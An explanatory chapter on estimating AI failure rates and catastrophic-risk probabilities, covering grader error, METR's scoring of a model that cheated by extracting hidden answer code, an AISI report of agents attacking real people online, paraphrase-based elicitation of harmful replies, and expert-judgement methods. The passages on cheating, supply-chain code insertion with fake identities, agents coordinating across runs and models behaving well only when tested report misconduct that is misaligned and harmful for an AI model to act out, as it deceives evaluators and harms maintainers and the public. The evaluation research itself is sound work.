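An engineer can see whether a relay operated, but deciding whether a model's reply is harmful takes judgement, and another model, the grader, usually does the judging. The grader's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful, and the grader catches all of these but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. It will flag about eleven of every 10,000 replies, ten of them wrongly, and the measured rate will be about eleven times the true one. If the grader instead misses half of the harmful replies and flags no harmless ones, the measured rate will be half the true one.

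Sometimes people can see exactly what a model did and still disagree about how to score it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, met this problem in June 2026 when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

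| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval around 11.3 hours includes neither of the other two figures. That interval covers only chance variation under one scoring rule, not the effect of choosing a different rule. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice.

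An engineer measuring a relay's failure rate can safely count a doubtful event as a failure. A time horizon measures ability, so the cautious choice is the opposite. In an inability argument, counting a doubtful run as a failure makes the model look less capable and therefore safer. A run in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals may well be right, but it is a judgement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

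### Ten runs out of 122

A month later, an AISI evaluation produced a failure count that depends on nearly every condition discussed so far. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

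The rate is 10/122, or 8.2% (exact 95% interval 4.0% to 14.6%). AISI catalogued 19 actions in those 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, so the other nine runs must have been with Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
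| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall 8.2% pools results from several models, so it depends on how often AISI ran each one and is not the rate of any single model. Without Mythos 5, it would have been 1 in 79, or about 1.3%.

The figure therefore describes, at most, runs with this mix of models on these two ranges in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the live internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

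Even for that population, the interval is too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained activity. The published counts don't show which runs influenced which, so outsiders can't use them to calculate an interval that accounts for the clustering.

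There is also a selection effect, as these 122 runs were chosen for study because a security alarm went off during them. The 8.2% rate leaves out earlier evaluations in which no alarm went off, which would make it too high for AISI's cyber testing in general. Unnoticed incidents in those evaluations would have the opposite effect, and AISI is auditing past work to look for them.

The figure therefore does not estimate how often the released models, with their filters on, attack strangers while doing ordinary work. AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. The rate also does not carry over to later models. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, meaning attacks through software that others rely on, more often in simulation than earlier OpenAI models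 had. The ten runs do refute any claim that these models would never do such a thing, though one run would have been enough.

### Users who search for failures

Unlike a power station triggering a relay, people who want forbidden help from an AI model try different ways of asking until one works. A low average failure rate therefore offers little protection against them.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. This is unsurprising, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one in 10,000 attempts.

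An attacker can get a harmful answer in fewer attempts by rewording a request than by repeating it. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, with no attempt to deceive. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in 8 million replies. For the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful answer, the estimate was 28%. Someone who tries a few dozen wordings and keeps the best can therefore get a failure rate far above the average for those wordings. For misuse, a safety case needs the failure probability of the worst prompt an attacker is likely to find, which attackers can then share.

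### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Popular models answer billions of queries, far more than any test can include. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get information from tests in which nothing went wrong. A query that produced a safe reply may still have had some chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they forecast how large it will be for the worst query in a much bigger set:

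1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

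The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the one called Gumbel.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6 and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10^4. The tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase cuts the exponent by a third again, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

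To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

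The average error, however, was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02, but a developer who multiplies a tiny probability by billions of queries needs the right power of ten.

The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model's replies, so it doesn't cover determined attackers. To save computing, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many different words. No experiment extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but checking this would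 be too expensive. Butler and Finelli's extrapolations for aircraft software had the same weakness.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any reply that a grading model classifies as harmful, rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. They avoid most of the computation through importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more readily, then sample from this unsafe version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If 200 of 500 replies are harmful, and each is 4,000 times likelier from the unsafe version, the estimate for the original model is 0.4/4,000, or 1 in 10,000.

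In tests by Angell and colleagues, this method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The brute-force figures came from 10,000 replies per query, which is too few to confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000, such as the paper's estimate of 5 in a trillion. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the worst case among unseen queries, but those queries were paraphrases from the same pool, and there were only a little over twice as many as in the sample.

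Newer work relaxes some of these requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often two frontier models and ten open ones use extreme amounts of computing resources on a reference set of prompts. Such estimates are also difficult to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a scoring rule for probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. The rule lets evaluators penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and it still works when a method wrongly returns zero.

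### Which parts are counted

To measure an AI model's failure rate, testers count the trials and the results that meet a fixed definition of failure. If the trials are independent, testers can calculate an exact confidence interval from these counts without further assumptions. Applying the rate to next month's users relies entirely on assumptions, and a developer who extrapolates to rarer failures must also assume the shape of the curve.

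Developers can check some of these assumptions with further measurements. They can compare a grader's verdicts with those of human experts on a sample of replies that includes some known failures. They can also publish a forecast before release and the real rate afterwards, as OpenAI's researchers did. Over several releases, the record of how far these forecasts miss would justify widening the interval on the next one by a stated factor, at least for common kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chat. A safety case that relies on a measured rate still needs someone to judge how hard attackers will search, what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked, and whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, because no count made before release can settle these questions.

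## How are probabilities obtained without a failure record, and how accurate have they been?

In the early 1970s, American regulators wanted to know how likely a large nuclear reactor was to melt its core. Such reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1.5% a year. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen therefore estimated the probability from the plant's parts, many of which did have failure records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the team's Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes the study as the first large-scale use of the method that most AI risk models now copy.

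### Splitting a harm into a chain of events

The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something that goes wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree runs backwards from a failure, such as no water reaching the core, to the combinations of pump faults, power cuts and human errors that could cause it. To find the probability of one path to disaster, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it:

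P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main emergency cooling fails in 1 in 100 of those breaks, and the reserve cooling also fails in 1 in 10 of those cases. All three failures together then have a probability of 1 in a million a year.

It is hard to estimate how likely a system is to fail when another has already failed. The reserve system's own test record might show 1 failure in 100, and an analyst who used that figure would get 1 in 10 million. But whatever stopped the main pumps, such as a flood, may well have reached the reserve pumps too. Where Rasmussen's team could not measure such links, it sometimes compromised by taking the geometric mean of the two extreme cases. If two components each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million demands if they are independent and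 once in 1,000 if they always fail together. The geometric mean of those two figures is about 1 in 32,000.

The study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the trees and wanted regulators to use them more. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group blamed thin data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and some questionable statistics. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. The study had drawn attention to accidents of that general kind, in which people mishandle a small leak, so the trees had identified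 a real weakness even though nobody could confirm the overall probability of a melt.

Multiplication also compounds errors. If ten factors are each 1.5 times too low, their product is 58 times too low. If each factor is instead randomly too high or too low by that amount, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of three or four. Shared optimism among the people who estimate the factors is therefore much more dangerous than independent errors of the same size.

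### Reference classes

Analysts estimate many of the factors from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one. They pick the class, count how often the event happened in it, and adjust for known differences.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger. His appendix to its 1986 report describes how a range safety officer estimated the reliability of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters from earlier rocket flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so 1 in 50 seemed fairer for mature rockets. Special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure per flight was about twice the rate for a single booster.

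The count of 121 is a fact, but the estimate varied fourfold depending on which rockets the officer thought the shuttle resembled. Choosing comparable cases is harder for an AI model that might help cause a new kind of cyber disaster. Past attacks by criminals, past releases of AI models and past introductions of powerful technologies are all plausible comparisons, but they give very different rates.

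### Delphi rounds

When no class fits, analysts ask people. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect opinions from experts without letting the most senior or talkative one dominate. In its basic form:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. An organiser circulates the answers and reasons without names.
3. The experts revise their answers, and the organiser repeats the exchange once or more.
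4. The organiser reports the median or mean of the last round, ideally with the spread.

In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production to a given level. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after further rounds of questions the highest was only about twice the lowest. Nobody has been able to check the answers. They may have converged because the rounds cleared up misunderstandings about the question or because the experts simply moved towards each other, and the narrower spread doesn't show which.

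### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi treats all experts alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, thought that experts' influence should depend on their performance, so he developed a method he called the classical model. The organiser asks the experts the questions of interest along with seed questions from the same field. The organiser knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For a panel on cybercrime, a seed question might be how many ransomware attacks a certain police force recorded last year. For every question, each expert gives three values, which they judge the true answer has a 5%, 50% (the median) and 95% chance of falling below.

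These three numbers create four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions p = 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organiser compares these with the proportions s that actually occurred over N seed questions:

D = 2N × sum over the four bins of s_i × ln(s_i / p_i)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match worsens. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the organiser reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one, which stops experts from scoring well with uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

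Suppose experts A and B answer ten seed questions. B's ranges are roughly half as wide as A's, so B's information score is 1.6 and A's is 0.8.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to median | Median to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 80% |
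| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 20% |

D is 0.89 for A and 6.2 for B. The question of interest might be whether more than 5% of a certain kind of attack would succeed with a new model's help. A gives this a probability of 30% and B gives it 5%. The weighted average is 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 5%, or about 25%, compared with 17.5% for an unweighted average.

Calibration usually affects the weights far more than information does, because it varies much more between experts. If six answers had fallen outside B's ranges, three on each side, B's calibration would drop to 0.002 and B's share of the weight to less than 0.5%. The full model can also exclude everyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is the one that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions, and here it could leave A with all the weight.

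American nuclear regulators adopted a formal procedure for expert judgement after critics objected to the loose use of judgement in a 1987 draft of their update to the Reactor Safety Study. For the final report, NUREG-1150 (1990), analysts picked the questions that mattered most to risk and had the least data. They trained panels of experts in stating probabilities and gave them time to study each question and break it down in their own way. After a panel had discussed the evidence, each member gave a probability distribution in a private interview. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights and recorded the reasoning.

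This made the judgements traceable, but they could still differ widely. For Peach Bottom, one of the five plants in the study, the analysts calculated the earthquake risk twice, each time using a different institution's expert assessment of how often strong shaking occurs. One calculation gave a mean core damage frequency of about 8 in 100,000 a year and the other about 3 in a million, a roughly 25-fold difference.

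### Chains for AI-assisted hacking

The fullest attempt to do this for AI comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model calculates expected damage per year as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

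The probability of success is itself broken into steps. These come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and include getting into a network, moving through it and escaping detection. An attack fails if any step fails, so the experts estimate each step's probability of success assuming the previous one worked.

The modellers first used crime statistics, security firms' reports and case studies to set a baseline for a world without useful AI. They then ranked the tasks in two tests of hacking ability by difficulty, and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given level. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the probability that the true value lay between those two limits. The modellers fitted a distribution to each set of answers and drew thousands of random samples from the whole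 chain of factors, using one expert's answers at a time. This produced a spread of possible annual losses in which every expert counts equally.

SaferAI approached 43 specialists for its human panel, and nine agreed. They gave two rounds of estimates, and between rounds superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments) chaired an online discussion. One ransomware model required 50 estimates from each person, so the panel covered only that model. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible values. Barrett and colleagues similarly used language models to assess confidence in a safety case.

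Human experts and a language model both gave estimates for the ransomware risk model. The language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of those implied by the humans' answers. If the same holds for the other eight risk models, they show less risk than human experts would estimate.

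The AI systems of autumn 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the language model, which had replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow ones and so cut off the high-damage tail. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right. The models are more useful for locating disagreement, because two people whose totals differ tenfold can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of getting past a firewall.

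Murray and colleagues asked no seed questions, so nobody knows which of the nine experts deserved more weight. As a partial substitute, they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people who know their colleagues disagree perhaps should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

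### What the modellers have not solved

Several people from SaferAI also worked on the paper by Jackson and colleagues, which describes problems with the method. Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent. This is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Estimating how the parameters depend on each other takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parameters, from ten pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten. The SaferAI models reduce the problem, but do not remove it, by tying every step to the same test scores.

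The models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other. They cover only some scenarios, and any path left out adds nothing to the total, so workshop participants suggested that many of today's estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help someone decide which defence to strengthen first, but it cannot support the claim a safety case needs to make, that risk is below a limit.

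Jackson and colleagues favour running several models with different assumptions and being more confident in the results when the models agree. Weather forecasters do this successfully, but they can check their combined forecasts against the actual weather. Teams that build their models from the same reports and interviews with the same few specialists may well agree because they have left out the same things.

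Workshop participants disagreed about using language models as experts. The models are cheap to run and do not tire, and few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. But the models' estimates reflect their training data, and using an AI system to help judge how dangerous AI systems are is circular. More capable systems might also slant their answers strategically.

### Forecasts of epidemics and global catastrophe

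Other researchers skip the chain and ask for the probability of the final harm. The largest such study on biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026, or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

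The median expert gave a probability of 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also guarded against attempts to bypass their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

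A forecaster who gives both the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates must think the virology result has at most a one-in-five chance of happening, because the 0.3% is an average over futures with and without that result, and the risk in futures with it is 1.5%. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Based on their own stated beliefs, many of the experts should then have raised their estimates about fivefold, unless they decided that the test meant less than they had supposed.

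The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

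The Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts from language models in September 2026, when its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading models regularly estimate catastrophic risks. The dashboard's headline figures are the medians of the four models' estimates.

| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
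|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, four language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

One of the four forecasts behind the AIRO median for 2050 is an outlier. Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5%, while the other three models must all have given at least 4.5%, because the median was 6% and the highest forecast was 7.5%. The four forecasts are in any case a poor substitute for four independent opinions, because the models learned from much the same text, including a great deal of human argument about AI risk.

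Wording and arithmetic can affect a judged probability more than the choice of experts does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, far above LEAP's 0.3% by 2030.

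Part of the gap comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. On the scale that MIT FutureTech published, it covers more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, a total surveillance state, or a global breakdown of truth and trust. Experts also answered by dividing 100 points among five levels of severity, and psychologists have found that people tend towards an equal split in such tasks, which here would put 20% in each level. The published figures are also averages. If 90 experts say 1% and ten say 91%, the average is 10% and the median is 1%. None of this shows that the LEAP figure is better, but a safety case that quoted either figure without the question experts were asked would mislead its readers.

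The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in how it framed one question. The question had asked panellists to predict a later collective verdict, which is different from asking how likely the event is.

### The record of Cooke's model

Seed questions have known answers, so researchers can test whether weighting by performance works. The fair test is cross-validation, in which they set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. A forecast scored on the same questions used to set its weights will almost always look good.

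Early results were mixed. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen retested 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage for performance weighting over equal weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke himself published a larger test in 2017, using 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored both methods on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do better in 26 or more about once in 1,000 times.

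The score in that test multiplies calibration by information. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high, so they won because their ranges were narrower. That works well for planning a budget, but someone guarding against a disaster may prefer a wider range that contains the truth more often. The 26 wins are therefore weaker support for using Cooke's weights in a safety case than they first appear. Individual experts did worse than either combination, and most of those in the 33 studies failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level, which is a strong reason not to base a risk figure on one person's judgement.

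### Shuttles and reactors

Records are long enough to check a few judged probabilities of disaster. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers gave the lowest. He pointed out that if the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

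The shuttles flew 135 missions and two were lost, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The loss rate was 1 in 68, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.2% to 5%. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Even the engineers may have been optimistic about the early flights, since NASA later calculated in retrospect that the risk was about 1 in 10 for those and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. Their estimate was still far closer than the managers', and the range safety officer had also come close by counting failures of other rockets.

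The Reactor Safety Study's 1975 estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years fits the accident record better than many people assume. Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies one expected core melt. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the estimated rate, three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The 95% interval for the rate, based on three events, runs from roughly 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year, so the 1975 estimate lies within it, towards the optimistic end.

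This comparison depends on choices that also arise when counting AI incidents. Three cores melted in the Fukushima accident, and counting each one separately raises the rate to 1 in 4,000. Some early reactors melted a little fuel without a major accident, and including them raises the rate further. The study was also about American plants, and the Soviet design at Chernobyl was very different.

At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the power that all three reactors depended on. NUREG-1150 had estimated that Peach Bottom, a plant of the same general type, would have about 4 or 5 core melts in a million reactor-years from faults inside the plant. Some of its estimates were much higher once they included fires and earthquakes. A reader who took the lower figure as the plant's total risk would have missed most of that risk.

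### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasts about AI ability can be checked quickly, and forecasters have tended to expect slower progress than occurred. Most people in the biological risk study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, years later than it did, and AI has probably also passed another of the study's thresholds. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and AI specialists had given 8.6%.

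In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models helped people with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests the models had helped less than they feared. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

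The errors run in both directions, so no simple correction will fix them. A safety case that relied on expert forecasts of when a dangerous ability would arrive would have put the danger too far in the future, while one that took a high test score as proof of real-world help to novices might have overstated the danger.

How well language models forecast is in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) bases the claim in its title on the institute's own test, and AIRO relies on that claim. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters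 Actually Said About ForecastBench* think that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and finance, and worse where data are sparse. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concluded that nobody had tested claims of parity carefully enough to rule out luck or the models' having seen leaked answers.

### From everyday questions to one-off catastrophes

Even if the parity claim is right, it provides very little evidence about the accuracy of a figure such as AIRO's 0.47%. Forecasting tests commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In one comparison in the review, an AI system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster scored 0.111.

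If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the error adds (f − p)² to the expected score. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds only 0.000081, about a thirty-seventh of the gap between 0.108 and 0.111, and even that gap is too small to be sure of. Someone could understate every rare danger tenfold and still rank among the world's best forecasters by this measure. Cooke's calibration test is also insensitive to such errors, because its outermost bins start at 5% and 95%.

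The rule of three applies to testing small probabilities directly too, so supporting a forecast of 0.1% takes about 3,000 unrelated possible events, none of which happens. One could run such a test by asking about thousands of individual dams or aircraft. But a forecaster can do well on dams by looking up how often dams fail, and the AI question is hard because no such rate exists.

Good results on everyday questions suggest that a forecaster reads evidence carefully and that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It is also reasonable to ignore forecasters who do badly on these questions. In the 2022 tournament, though, participants who were more accurate on short-term questions did not hold systematically different views about the risk of human extinction, so their accuracy gave no reason to raise or lower the long-term estimate.

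Researchers can check the intermediate steps sooner. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of nearer-term questions whose answers would change their view of AI risk. LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and researchers could test parts of many models against the timing and causes of such events. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing a model's estimate for a single step, such as how much AI helps a novice hacker, with the result of a randomised trial before feeding that result into the model. If a risk model passed several such tests, those steps would deserve more trust, but the accuracy of its total would still depend on the links between them and on the paths that its builders left out.

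## How can an assessor state confidence in a judged probability?

Suppose a panel of experts judges that a new AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to cause a cyber disaster in any one year. A reader cannot tell from the number alone whether the panel traced every step of an attack and tested several of those steps, or settled on a round figure that nobody objected to. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers have developed four main ways to supply this information.

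| Way of stating the estimate | What the panel might report |
|---|---|
| Distribution over the rate | The rate is as likely to be above 1 in 1,000 as below it, with a 90% chance of lying between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Probability interval | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Belief function | A weight of 0.0001 on disaster, 0.99 on no disaster, and 0.0099 on "don't know" |
| Separate rating | 1 in 1,000, from weak evidence |

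### A distribution over the rate

The panel can express its uncertainty about the annual rate as a probability distribution over the possible values. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the rate by ten.

A reader can calculate almost any statistic about the rate from a full distribution. Under the lognormal curve that fits the panel's report, there is a 31% chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 500. The average rate, which is also the panel's probability of a disaster next year, is about 1 in 375. This is higher than the middle value of 1 in 1,000 because the high rates raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it. "1 in 1,000, give or take a factor of ten" is therefore ambiguous, since 1 in 1,000 could be the middle value or the average. If the panel meant the average, its middle value would be about 1 in 2,700.

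The main objection is that experts don't know enough to specify a full distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on such a curve. The rest of the curve, including the high failure rates that dominate the average, then comes from the assumption that it is lognormal. Supporters can reply that an assessor need not pick a shape, since conservative Bayesian inference needs only the few points an expert will defend.

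### Whether anyone needs a probability of a probability

Some theorists object to the idea of a second-order probability, meaning a probability that another probability has a given value. Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that second-order probabilities make no difference to a single bet. Someone who must bet once on a coin that may be loaded either way can only average over the possible loadings and bet as though the coin were fair. By the same reasoning, a Bayesian with one decision to make about next year needs only the panel's average.

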